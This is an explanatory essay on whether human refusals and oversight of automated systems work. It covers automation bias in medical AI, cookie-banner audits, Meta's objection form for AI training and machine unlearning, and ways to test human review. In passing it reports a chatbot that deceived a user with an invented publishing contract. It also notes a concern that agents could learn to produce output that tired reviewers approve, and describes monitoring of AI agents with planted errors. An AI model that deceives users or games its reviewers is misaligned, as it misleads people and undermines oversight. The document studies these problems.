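A common proposal for keeping people alert is to have them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes this habit as part of well-judged reliance, and Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first. The idea is that someone who has worked through the evidence will treat the AI's answer as one more piece of it.

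The heart-sound study tested this by randomly assigning half the participants to judge before seeing the AI's answer. Overall, they did no better than the others. In the last stage they did worse, getting 52.08 percent right compared with 64.58 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The gap is less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance, but it shows no sign of the benefit the researchers had predicted.

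In the last stage, any participant who changed an answer to match the AI replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The judge-first group initially wrote down enough right answers to match its unaided accuracy, but then gave up many of them. This resembles the analysts who had taken a side and dropped it when the agent disagreed. People who judge first form their own opinion, but they may still abandon it when the AI disagrees.

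The method may still be worth using for other reasons. It records what the person thought beforehand, so a hospital can count how often the AI changed a right answer to a wrong one. It may also help doctors maintain their skills. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of procedures before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4 percent afterwards. That was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain some of the decline.

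In the heart-sound experiment, the AI got steadily worse in the same order for everyone, so fatigue could account for part of the falling accuracy. The mismatched pictures also make the last stage hard to interpret. A real malfunction would probably be subtler and so harder to notice, but a doctor with a patient in the room would also have a history, vital signs and the chance to listen again with a stethoscope.

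### Automation bias in mammography

Experiments had already shown that wrong advice can make trained mammogram readers worse. In one described by The Transmitter, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers with the software. Sánchez reports that in a later experiment led by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch, mammogram readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

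That review treats such findings cautiously because they come from single experiments in simulated conditions. It also cites a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's errors. The heart-sound study extends this work from isolated wrong suggestions to a system that breaks down altogether. Dratsch's readers had to notice individual wrong answers, while Schlicker's participants could also have noticed that the system itself was failing, but few did.

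### Experts who ignore good advice

People also reject correct answers from an AI. In the first stage of the heart-sound study, participants would have scored 90 percent by copying the AI every time. They scored 81.45 percent, so they rejected between 10 and 21 percent of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one mistake.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found the same problem in an experiment with 180 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of almost two-thirds of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve diagnoses on average. The radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions, but not far enough. Diagnoses improved when the AI's predictions were confident and got worse when they were uncertain.

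The radiologists' second mistake was treating the AI's assessment as independent of their own. Both assessments were based on the same X-ray, so a shadow that caused an error in one could easily cause the same error in the other. Radiologists who forget this become too confident whenever the two agree. By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues report that giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their diagnoses.

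In another trial, which Sánchez reviews, doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They scored 76 percent with it and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent.

So a warning to trust AI less would help some reviewers and hurt others. The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to overturn by accident. An AI that is wrong 10 percent of the time gives nine correct answers for every wrong one, so a doctor who wrongly overturns 5 percent of its correct answers must catch 45 percent of its mistakes to break even. If the AI were wrong half the time, the same doctor would improve on it by catching slightly more than 5 percent of its mistakes.

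Doctors and AI can work well together. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and cut the work of reading scans by 44 percent. Sánchez concludes that AI has helped doctors in narrow detection tasks like this one, but that the much more limited evidence on open-ended diagnosis shows no such gain.

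Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to use the predictions better, most X-rays should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. That would avoid both kinds of misplaced trust and save time, since radiologists took longer with the AI's help. But no one would review the cases sent to the AI. If the software failed as it did in the heart-sound study, even the 58 percent of errors that the participants caught would get through, so a hospital would have to keep sending some of those X-rays to a radiologist who hadn't seen the AI's answer.

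## Cookie banners and AI training: refusals that are ignored or come too late

The analysts and doctors in those experiments were judging other people's cases. Someone who clicks "reject" on a cookie banner, or fills in a form to keep their posts out of an AI model, is refusing on their own behalf. Outsiders can test whether a website honours the click, but what an AI company does with the form is much harder to check. Once training is over, the company may have no practical way to honour the request.

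### How a banner passes on a refusal

Most commercial websites contain code from other companies, such as advertising networks. When a page loads, this code makes the visitor's browser contact those companies' servers. The browser often sends them a cookie, a small stored file that can hold an identifying number. A company with code on many sites can use this number to follow one browser from site to site. European law generally requires a site to get the visitor's consent before it uses cookies it doesn't strictly need.

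Many sites rent their banner from a specialist firm that follows a standard written by IAB Europe, an advertising industry association. Under this standard, as Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019) explain in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, the banner's software turns the visitor's clicks into a "consent string" and stores it in the browser. The string is a short code that lists the purposes and companies the visitor has allowed. Advertisers' scripts on the page can then request the string, or the browser sends it to the advertisers in a web address.

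Nothing in this process blocks trackers. Sites still contact the advertising companies, attach the visitor's opt-out, and trust the companies to throw the data away. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) calls this a fundamental design flaw of online advertising.

Researchers audit a cookie banner with software that opens a fresh browser, loads the page, and records every cookie and request. The software clicks "reject" and records them again, then repeats the visit in another fresh browser and clicks "accept". The difference between the two visits is an estimate of the effect of refusal.

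### What the audits found

In their September 2019 audit, Matte and colleagues crawled 28,257 European websites, of which 1,426 had a banner built to the industry standard. On 141 of those, about one in ten, the banner registered consent before the visitor had made any choice. The researchers then tried to refuse by hand on 560 sites and found no way to do so on 38. Of the 508 where they could refuse and check the result, 27 stored consent to all five purposes anyway. Another 34 stored consent to some of the purposes, but the researchers didn't count these sites because they might claim a different legal basis for those purposes.

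The 5 percent failure rate may understate how often refusals are ignored, because this audit mainly checked what the banner recorded. Trackers can keep running even when a banner correctly records "no", so newer audits focus on the cookies and requests themselves.

*Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (2025) examined popular English-language sites from eight places, including Ireland, California and Singapore, in October 2024. After the study's software had rejected everything it could, 43 percent of cookies were used despite the rejection. Only 3.8 percent of sites enforced the visitor's choices on every cookie. This standard was strict, since a site failed if it used a single cookie that its banner hadn't declared. Undeclared cookies, which visitors can't reject, were the most common fault.

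The most recent large audit is more encouraging about the reject button. Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, visited 3,000 sites from the UK in May 2026. Of the 2,061 that loaded, 1,058 showed a cookie notice. They counted requests to known trackers:

| Visitor's action | Mean tracker requests per site | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 43.4 | 16 |
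| Reject | 44.5 | 18 |
| Accept | 218.5 | 51 |

Judging by the means, rejecting avoided about 80 percent of the requests that accepting would have triggered. The means come from somewhat different sets of sites, because the software couldn't both accept and reject on every site. Of the 590 sites where it could, 451 made fewer tracker requests after a rejection than after an acceptance, 101 made the same number and 38 made more. Rejecting therefore produced no visible reduction on nearly a quarter of these sites, although some of the ties may be sites that hardly track anyone.

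Clarke and Mehrnezhad also report that 62 percent of sites made more tracker requests after a rejection than when no choice was made. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because the mean rose by only about one request and a page rarely loads exactly the same advertisements twice.

The first row of the table shows the bigger problem. At the median site, the browser had contacted trackers 16 times before the visitor answered. Those requests had passed the point of no return before the visitor could click, as with the bank's rejection letter. Some of the requests may be lawful, because the UK has exempted certain low-risk cookies from consent since February 2026.

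### Signals that companies disregard

Visitors can also refuse without a banner by turning on the Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that signals to every site not to sell or share their personal information. California law requires businesses to respect it. MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026) reports that the auditing firm webXray tested 7,587 sites with and without the setting. According to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026), the firm found that Google continued to track users in 86 percent of cases despite the signal, Meta in 69 percent and Microsoft in 50 percent.

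The companies dispute this. Google told The Markup that the audit rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of its products. Microsoft said it stops sharing data for personalised advertising when it receives the signal, but needs some cookies for operational purposes. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that WebXray has a commercial interest, since it sells its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations.

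The disagreement is partly about what an audit can show. WebXray can detect a Google cookie arriving in the browser, but not whether Google's servers then use it for advertising. Google and Microsoft could settle the question by not setting the cookies, which webXray's engineers say would take only slight changes to the code. Until then, users have to take the companies' word that their refusals worked.

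Regulators can demand more evidence than outside researchers can. In *Cookies placed without consent* (2025), the French regulator CNIL announced a €150 million fine against the clothing retailer SHEIN. When visitors clicked "Refuse all", the site still placed new cookies and kept reading old ones. About 12 million people in France visited it each month. The CNIL inspected the site in August 2023 and issued the fine in September 2025, and SHEIN changed the site in between.

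The health publisher Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million in California in 2025. Investigators had opted out through a link in the page footer, the cookie banner and the Global Privacy Control. According to Kelley Drye's *California AG focuses on contracts, opt-outs, and consumer disclosures in Healthline settlement* (2025), they allege that 82 advertising tags still fired afterwards and that the company passed on the titles of articles people had read. On a health site, those titles can reveal a reader's illness. *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) describes the most recent case, a $910,986 settlement with the company Polaris. California's privacy agency had observed the company's "Decline All" button setting off a Meta tracker.

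### The work of finding "reject"

A reject button that works is of little use to people who can't find it. Guo and Wei (2026), in *The Privacy Placebo*, use the term "performative scrolling" for moving carefully through a consent notice in a way that looks like reading but rarely changes the decision. Their Performative Scrolling Index measures how much the design demands of a visitor before an alternative to "accept" becomes visible and usable:

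PSI = α × (*D* ÷ *vh*) + β × *T* + γ × *F* + δ × *H*

*D* is the distance scrolled and *vh* is the height of the screen, so the first term measures scrolling in screens. *T* is the time in seconds, *F* is the number of times a keyboard user's selection loops without making progress, and *H* is the number of hidden controls the visitor must uncover. The auditor chooses the four weights, which default to 1. A banner that makes the visitor scroll one screen, wait 0.7 seconds and open one collapsed panel therefore scores 2.7.

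Guo and Wei had software take the shortest visible route on 500 websites, on desktop and mobile screens and with a pointer and a keyboard. Of 2,000 attempts, 1,327 gave usable results. The median score was 2.1 on desktop with a pointer and 3.5 on mobile with a keyboard. It was 1.1 for banners that showed the alternative next to "accept" and 4.2 for those that spread the choice over several steps.

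The score has no natural unit, because nothing makes one second equivalent to one hidden panel. Guo and Wei recommend reading the four components separately and say the index measures neither comprehension nor how common bad banners are. It also probably understates the work of refusing, because the count stops at the first control that leads away from full acceptance, which may be a "customize" button with a page of switches behind it. The software is also already set up to find such controls, while a person has to read the labels.

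The extra effort of refusing is small on each site but adds up. If refusing takes two seconds longer than accepting, someone who meets 20 banners a day and always refuses spends about four extra hours a year on them. People who use screen readers, which read pages aloud, can take much longer to find the notice. Clarke and Mehrnezhad found that only 39 percent of notices were announced as soon as the page loaded, so a blind visitor may go through much of the page before learning that there was anything to refuse.

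### Meta's objection form

In April 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would train its AI models on the public posts and comments of adult users in the EU. It would also use people's conversations with its AI assistant, but not their private messages to friends and family. Meta notified users in its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form. Training would begin on 27 May, so users had about six weeks to object, or less if they saw the notice late.

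Meta did not ask for consent. It relied on "legitimate interests", a ground in the GDPR that lets a company use personal data without permission if its interests outweigh those of the people concerned. People can object, but the company uses their data unless they do. Meta therefore treated someone who never saw the email, or had abandoned an old account, the same as someone who was happy to contribute.

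Objecting through the form kept a user's own posts out of training, but Meta could still use a friend's public post about that user. People who had never had an account could also appear in such posts, and they got no notice.

The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's AI training. On 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start, the court refused to grant an interim injunction. Its preliminary view was that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and could not pursue it as effectively by less intrusive means. The judges accepted that the posts might include sensitive information and data about children and third parties, but they gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object or make their posts private.

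The last point is reasonable for users who read the notice in time, but it doesn't help people who missed the notice or had no account. The court in effect counted a refusal they couldn't practically make as one of their protections. The ruling came from an urgent procedure, so it was not a final judgment on whether the training was lawful.

An objection sent in June could keep a user's posts out of later training, but it couldn't reverse training that had already happened. It is hard for outsiders to tell when an objection became too late, because nobody outside Meta can see a post enter or leave a training set, whereas a cookie auditor can click "reject" and watch what the browser does. If Meta copied posts into a dataset weeks before training on them, it could have honoured objections sent after the published deadline, up until training began. If it trained on them from the first day,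 the published deadline was the actual cutoff.

### Taking data out of a trained model

To train a language model, software reads batches of text and slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, after each batch. Each adjustment builds on the previous ones. One person's posts may affect many weights, and nothing marks which part of a weight came from whom, so an engineer can't delete a post from the model as they could from a file.

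The reliable remedy is to delete the posts and retrain the model from scratch, which takes far too much computation to do for every request. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, proposes a method that requires less retraining. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a model on each part and combines their answers. If there are 20 equal parts and a person's data is all in one of them, deleting it means retraining only that part's model, which is about 5 percent of the work.

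The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If 100 people ask for deletion and their data is spread at random over the 20 parts, there is about a 90 percent chance that every part needs retraining. Models trained on a twentieth of the data also tend to be worse, which is a serious drawback for a company that collected the posts to get more data.

Other methods train the existing model a little further so that it becomes less likely to reproduce the unwanted material. They take much less computation, but the material may remain in the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested methods of this kind that also try to preserve the model's other abilities. After this training, the models retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. The figure rose to 83 percent when the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight less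 precisely, a routine way to reduce the computing resources a model needs. The extra training had apparently changed the weights so little that rounding them undid most of its effect.

How much this matters depends on what the person wanted to prevent. Someone worried that a chatbot will reveal their address may be satisfied with a filter that keeps it out of the answers, even though the model's weights stay the same. A filter doesn't help someone who doesn't want to contribute to Meta's product at all. Retraining without their posts would meet that wish, but the new model would behave almost exactly like the old one, because one person's posts are a tiny share of the data. A company will be reluctant to spend millions on so small a change, so collecting refusals before training starts is much more practical.

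### Murky consent

Even if every reject button worked and every form arrived in time, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove would still doubt most of the approvals. In *Murky Consent*, he argues that privacy consent is fictitious most of the time. American law often infers it from people's failure to opt out, which he says "signifies nothing". European law requires an active yes, but people face requests from thousands of organisations and can't work out what each will do with their data. In his view, even experts can't fully understand what algorithms will do with it.

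He thinks better notices won't solve this, because a notice short enough to read is too vague to inform anyone. He proposes that the law should still accept the fiction that clicking "accept" is consent, but give that consent less legal force. A click would give a company only a weak, restricted licence, which a regulator could declare invalid. The company would have to obtain consent appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risks.

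If clicking "accept" counts as full consent, a health site may send advertisers the titles of articles a visitor reads, provided its notice mentioned this somewhere. Under Solove's rules, the site would also have to show that readers could reasonably expect this, which would be difficult. But a regulator or court would have to decide what people reasonably expect, leaving companies less certain about what they may do.

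Solove's argument weakens the case for honoring acceptances much more than refusals. People need to know roughly what a risk is to accept it sensibly, but they can decline an offer because they don't understand it. A refusal given without reading the notice can therefore deserve full respect, even when an acceptance given that way deserves very little.

### The illusion of opting

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) is about larger choices than whether to accept cookies. Ji takes the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big decisions that change a person, can't be reversed, and are made with awareness of the life not chosen. She contrasted it with drifting, or sliding into a future through habit or circumstance. Ji worries that AI systems that rank careers or recommend plans can make drifting look like opting, because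 people have plenty of options and nobody forces them, even though the system has already shaped what seems realistic or desirable.

Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry. A chatbot praised his poems for months, then promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and named a place to meet the agent. He prepared for the meeting, but neither the contract nor the agent existed. Ji's computer science student is a better example of the subtler problem, because the chatbot simply deceived the guard. AI made the student's degree look like a safe choice while automating the entry-level jobs it was supposed to lead to.

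The idea is hard to apply. Parents, teachers and job markets also shape what people think is possible, and Ji doesn't offer a clear way to tell when AI influence has made a real choice illusory. Coin flips made it possible to measure the agent's influence on the farming analysts, but nobody can assign careers by coin flip.

Objecting to AI training is a much smaller decision than choosing a career, though it can be just as irreversible. Ji wants institutions to acknowledge and repair the loss of alternatives when an AI-guided path fails, and that demand applies well here too. A company that receives an objection after training can't restore the user's earlier choice, but it could tell the user which models were trained on their posts and keep the posts out of the next one.

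### Refusing by default

Solove opposes replacing consent with government decisions about which uses of data are allowed, because this would require extensive government control and override people who willingly trade their data for discounts or free services. There is also evidence that compliance with consent rules can improve. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived versions of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. The compliance rate, judged mainly by whether a banner that needed a reject option had one, rose from 2.94 percent in 2018 to 30.66 percent in 2024. It was higher where regulators had been more active.

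That is a correlation, and a reject button doesn't always work. But the UK audit suggests the button usually prevents a good deal of tracking, so abolishing it would leave people worse off unless the replacement were strict.

Not having to refuse at all would help people more. The Global Privacy Control saves them from answering every banner, but it is still a request that companies can disregard. A site could instead hold back the trackers' code until the visitor consents. Ignoring the banner would then count as a refusal, and the browser would never contact the tracker. An auditor could check this easily, because any optional tracker request before consent would be a violation, whatever the company said about its servers.

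For AI training, the equivalent is to use only the posts of people who have agreed. Suppose 30 of every 100 users would rather keep their posts out, but only three of them send the opt-out form. Under an opt-out rule like Meta's, the company trains on the posts of 97 people, including 27 who didn't want it to. If the company instead has to ask first, and only ten of the 70 willing users answer, it loses the posts of 60 people who wouldn't have minded.

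The second mistake is larger in this example but much easier to correct, since the company can ask those 60 people again before training the next model but can't practically remove the other 27 people's posts from the current one. This is a strong argument for asking first, at least when the posts are personal. The main argument against it is that a model trained on ten people's posts instead of 97 may be noticeably worse, especially in languages with few speakers, and much of the harm would fall on those speakers. A company that insists on an opt-out for this reason could at least accept objections until the day each training run begins and publish that date in advance.

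## What the cases share, and how to test whether a refusal works

Auditors test a cookie banner by clicking "reject" and recording what the browser does next. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for the people who sign off on insurance denials, police risk scores or air strikes, so we know much less about whether their refusals work. The table compares the cases. Where there was no known deadline, it gives the time people took, if anyone has reported it.

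| Case | Who was asked | Default action | Approval window | What they could see | Did refusing change the outcome? | How we know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe test car | Operator in the car | Car drives on | Negative after the alert; a few seconds for someone watching the road | The road | Too late after the alert, probably possible before it | Crash data and video |
| Patriot, Tornado | Battery crew | Unclear | About a minute | A missile symbol, no friendly reply | Probably would have | Military inquiries |
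| Patriot, F/A-18 | Tactical director | Fires once a launcher is ready | Until he gave the order, then seconds to abort | A false missile track | Withholding the order would have | An Army psychologist and unnamed sources |
| Lavender | Intelligence officers | No strike | No known deadline; about 20 seconds used | Little more than a name | Presumably | Anonymous officers, whom the army disputes |
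| Cigna | Company doctors | No denial | No known deadline; 1.2 seconds used on average | Billing codes, no patient records | Presumably | Internal documents and former staff; Cigna disputes the time |
| Polish job centres | Clerks | Software's profile stands | Not reported | Their own interview | Yes | Reported override rate |
| VioGén | Police officers | Software's score stands | Not reported | The woman's statement | Yes, raising the score could bring more protection | Study and outside audit |
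| IPIC | Caseworkers | No action | No known deadline | Unclear | It should | Home Office's untested account |
| Uber accounts | Risk team | Unclear | Not reported | Fraud flags, seldom the driver's side | Uber didn't show that it could | Court ruling |
| SCHUFA | Lenders' staff | Unclear | Not reported | A score without its factors | Unknown | Court findings |
| Claude Code | Programmers | Command doesn't run | No deadline | The command | Yes, for that command | Planted commands |
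| Farming analysis | Analysts | None; the analyst chose | About an hour for five decisions | The data and the agent's arguments | Yes | Coin flips |
| Heart sounds | Doctors and students | None; the participant chose | Unlimited replays | The recording and the AI's answer | Yes | Recordings with known answers |
| Cookie banners | Website visitors | Some trackers load | Negative for trackers that load first | The banner | Usually, but not on every site | Automated visits |
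| Meta's AI training | Facebook and Instagram users | Meta uses the posts | About six weeks | A notice and a form | Only before training, and outsiders can't check | Meta's statements and a court ruling |

Few of these cases show that a refusal had no effect. The clearest examples are the websites that stored full consent after a visitor had refused. In Tempe, and with trackers that load before the banner, people could refuse only when it was too late to change the outcome. In most of the other cases, people could probably have refused in time but seldom did.

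A system that waits for approval may protect people no better than one that goes ahead by default. Nothing happened until the Lavender officers, Cigna's doctors and Anthropic's testers said yes, but they mostly did so within seconds or without noticing the danger.

The best evidence comes from the cases with the lowest stakes. Researchers could plant commands, flip coins and reload websites because a wrong answer had no serious consequences. For air strikes and police protection, the public has to rely mostly on testimony and override rates. The organisations that run those reviews could do similar tests, with simulations replacing live cases when a mistake would be dangerous.

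### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that someone overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: they can change the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: they know enough to recognise a risk and choose a way to reduce it.
- Self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it out, which may be impossible for someone who is exhausted or too bored to pay attention.
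- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk and do the job properly.

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to work, such as a broken stop button. The hypothetical loan officer's "disagree" button is also a pseudo-option. An unattractive option is still a real one. A worker may have good reason not to halt a whole production line, but a working stop button still gives them that option.

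On their account, the first three conditions make a person morally responsible. An officer who had no way to stop the letter is therefore not responsible for it. An officer who knew the letter was wrong and could have stopped it, but didn't care, is responsible yet still ineffective.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the context. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) instead assess oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Harm reduction is a better basis for a test, because a reviewer may seem to meet all four conditions and still miss most errors. The conditions are more useful for finding out why a review failed.

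### Testing a refusal in five steps

| Step | Question | Conditions it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace a refusal | Does the outcome change? | Causal power |
| 2. Time the review | Is the approval window long enough? | Epistemic access, and causal power if the window is extremely short |
| 3. Seed known errors | How many do reviewers refuse? | Epistemic access and self-control |
| 4. Compare yes with no | Does refusing take more effort? | Fitting intentions |
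| 5. Follow refusals afterwards | Does anyone reverse or punish them? | Causal power and fitting intentions |

An evaluator can trace a refusal by approving one test case, refusing an identical one, and following both to the end. The evaluator should check whether the letter went out or the payment stopped, not just whether a status changed in a log. The evaluator should also check whether the software sends the refused proposal to someone else or gets the same result another way. For missiles or a live database, the test has to use a copy that matches the real system.

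That match can be hard to ensure, because a safeguard may exist only on paper. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks make testable claims about their AI agents. A claim would fail if a documented control were missing from the running system, or if the approval logs showed people approving requests by reflex.

Timing a review means measuring how long competent people take to check a case properly and comparing that with the time reviewers actually have. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. If a proper check took a minute, they could have finished only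 20 of the 82.

Some of the time in which a refusal could work may pass before the reviewer sees anything. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) divides the delay into the time from an agent's action until monitoring software flags it, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy. Suppose a payment becomes irreversible after an hour, the software takes ten minutes to flag it, and the flag waits 45 minutes in a queue. The reviewer then has five minutes to understand the problem and stop the payment.

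Seeding errors works best if reviewers haven't seen the cases before and independent experts have settled the right answers. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, also recommend recording false alarms. They measure how well reviewers tell errors from sound cases with a standard index:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors refused) − *z*(share of sound cases refused)

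Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer who refuses 30 percent of errors and 5 percent of sound cases scores about 1.1. A reviewer who refuses 30 percent of each group has a score of 0, because their refusals are no better than random. In one of Gan and Gan's simulations, people with the same skill detected 21.5 percent of errors when they refused 5 percent of sound cases, and 50.6 percent when they refused 20 percent.

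The evaluator also has to decide where to plant the errors. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, less than 0.01 percent of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. Planting errors only in the reviewers' queue would leave the rest untested. The paper proposes planting flaws across all agent activity and counting those that get past both the monitoring software and the people. Someone must be ready to stop any planted error that gets through.

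One can compare the effort of approving and refusing mostly by counting the clicks, seconds and explanations each requires. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must report every override may let an error pass if they doubt they can justify the override.

Tracking refusals for several months can reveal pressure that the screen doesn't show. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding not hurt a person's career where managers measure throughput. An evaluator could compare the performance ratings of people who refuse often and people who refuse rarely but handle similar cases. Reversals are harder to interpret because a supervisor who reverses a refusal may be right. If the refused case was a seeded error, though, the reversal was certainly a mistake.

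### A worked example

Suppose a benefits agency plants 200 wrong decisions among its reviewers' ordinary files. The reviewers refuse 60 of them, so the detection rate is 30 percent. Of those 60 refusals, 45 hold, or 75 percent. If every approved error would have gone ahead, the review stops

0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225

or 22.5 percent of the errors. The other 155 get through. With 200 cases, the uncertainty is moderate, and the true figure probably lies between about 17 and 29 percent.

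The 15 refusals that didn't hold may be the easiest to fix. Suppose supervisors reversed ten, and five arrived after the agency had already acted. If the agency made every refusal hold, the share stopped would rise to 30 percent, even if the reviewers didn't improve. If it instead gave reviewers better files and doubled the detection rate, the share would rise to 45 percent, and doing both would raise it to 60 percent.

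A smaller test can still expose a weak review, but less precisely. If reviewers catch none of 30 seeded errors, their true detection rate could still be about 10 percent, because reviewers with that rate would miss all 30 about 4 percent of the time. Showing with similar confidence that the rate was below 1 percent would take about 300 misses in a row.

The result also goes out of date if reviewers lose skill. Gan and Gan simulated organisations whose staff work alongside an automated checker and lose skill without practice. With the best checker, staff and software together caught 99.3 percent of errors, compared with 86.8 percent with the weakest. But when the checker first failed, staff who had relied on the best one caught only 21.5 percent, while those who had used the weakest caught 75 percent. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions.

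Some regulators already require practice for this reason. Licensed reactor operators in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay active. Those who fall short need 40 hours under supervision before they can resume. An organisation could similarly test its reviewers at intervals with the software's advice switched off.

### Green's case for approving the system first

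Researchers disagree about what to do when a review fails these tests. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect.

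The policies can also make matters worse by making a flawed system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, it raises the concerns about accuracy and due process that the court hoped discretion would resolve.

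Green proposes that agencies justify a high-stakes system in writing before they use it. They would have to show that software suits the decision, that this software is trustworthy, and that experiments support any proposed human review. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

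Michigan's experience with unemployment fraud gives some support to both human review and Green's criticism of it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, report that an audit found errors in 93 percent of the fraud findings the state's software made alone, and in 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, but the reviewers probably prevented many false accusations. Yet even with a person reviewing its findings, a system that is wrong about 44 of every 100 people it accuses should not be in use.

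Green's proposal would put the burden of proof on the agency, which is fair because the agency controls the evidence. But a council can rubber-stamp a plan as easily as an officer can a file. If the agency has already bought the software and dismissed the staff who did the work, refusal may no longer be practical. The council would have to decide before the agency signs the contract, and it would need access to the test results.

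### Mitchell and colleagues' case for redesigning the work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that adding a person isn't enough, but want to redesign systems around that person's needs. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly approve an agent's work lose the attention and skill they need to judge it.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers who treat approvals as evidence of good work may train agents to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. They don't measure how often this happens.

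Their proposals would change both the software and the reviewer's job. Agents would ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and would group related actions for review together. Before a consequential step, the software might prompt the reviewer to state the assumption behind the approval. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They would also choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the output, and drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

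Mitchell and colleagues would also use seeded errors, and treat a missed one as a reason for a break, rotation or retraining. This is sensible, because reviewers who fear punishment for a miss may start refusing everything that looks unfamiliar. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may work towards whatever the employer measures.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a longer plan is still running. This is their reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. In response to another objection, they agree that better tools would help, but argue that no screen design can make up for an unsuitable reviewer or an exhausting shift.

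The evidence for individual remedies is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the AI's. Green cites experiments in which this helped, but it didn't help in the heart-sound study. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most work on oversight is conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. This limitation weakens the case for both Green's pessimism and Mitchell and colleagues' hopes for better design.

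The two approaches are compatible for most systems. They differ most when nobody yet knows whether the reviewers can catch errors. Green would keep a high-stakes government system out of use until the agency had evidence that they can. That seems right for police risk scores or benefit fraud detection, where the people affected can't opt out. The same requirement would be excessive for a programmer using an agent on their own computer, where better prompts and automatic checks make more sense than a public vote.

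### What a signature is worth

A signature may be useful even if the signer rarely changes anything. It gives the affected person someone to question and a court someone to call as a witness. Signers who expect to explain themselves may also be more careful. At Cigna, people could link one patient's case to a doctor who denied claims in bulk only because the doctor's name was on the denial letter.

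*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) offers a more principled version of this defence. It argues that a public body keeps its democratic legitimacy only if it can attribute every outcome to a responsible human, including outcomes that software helped produce. But it also requires that these people have real discretion and something to fear from punishment, which rules out a clerk who can be punished for a decision but couldn't have changed it.

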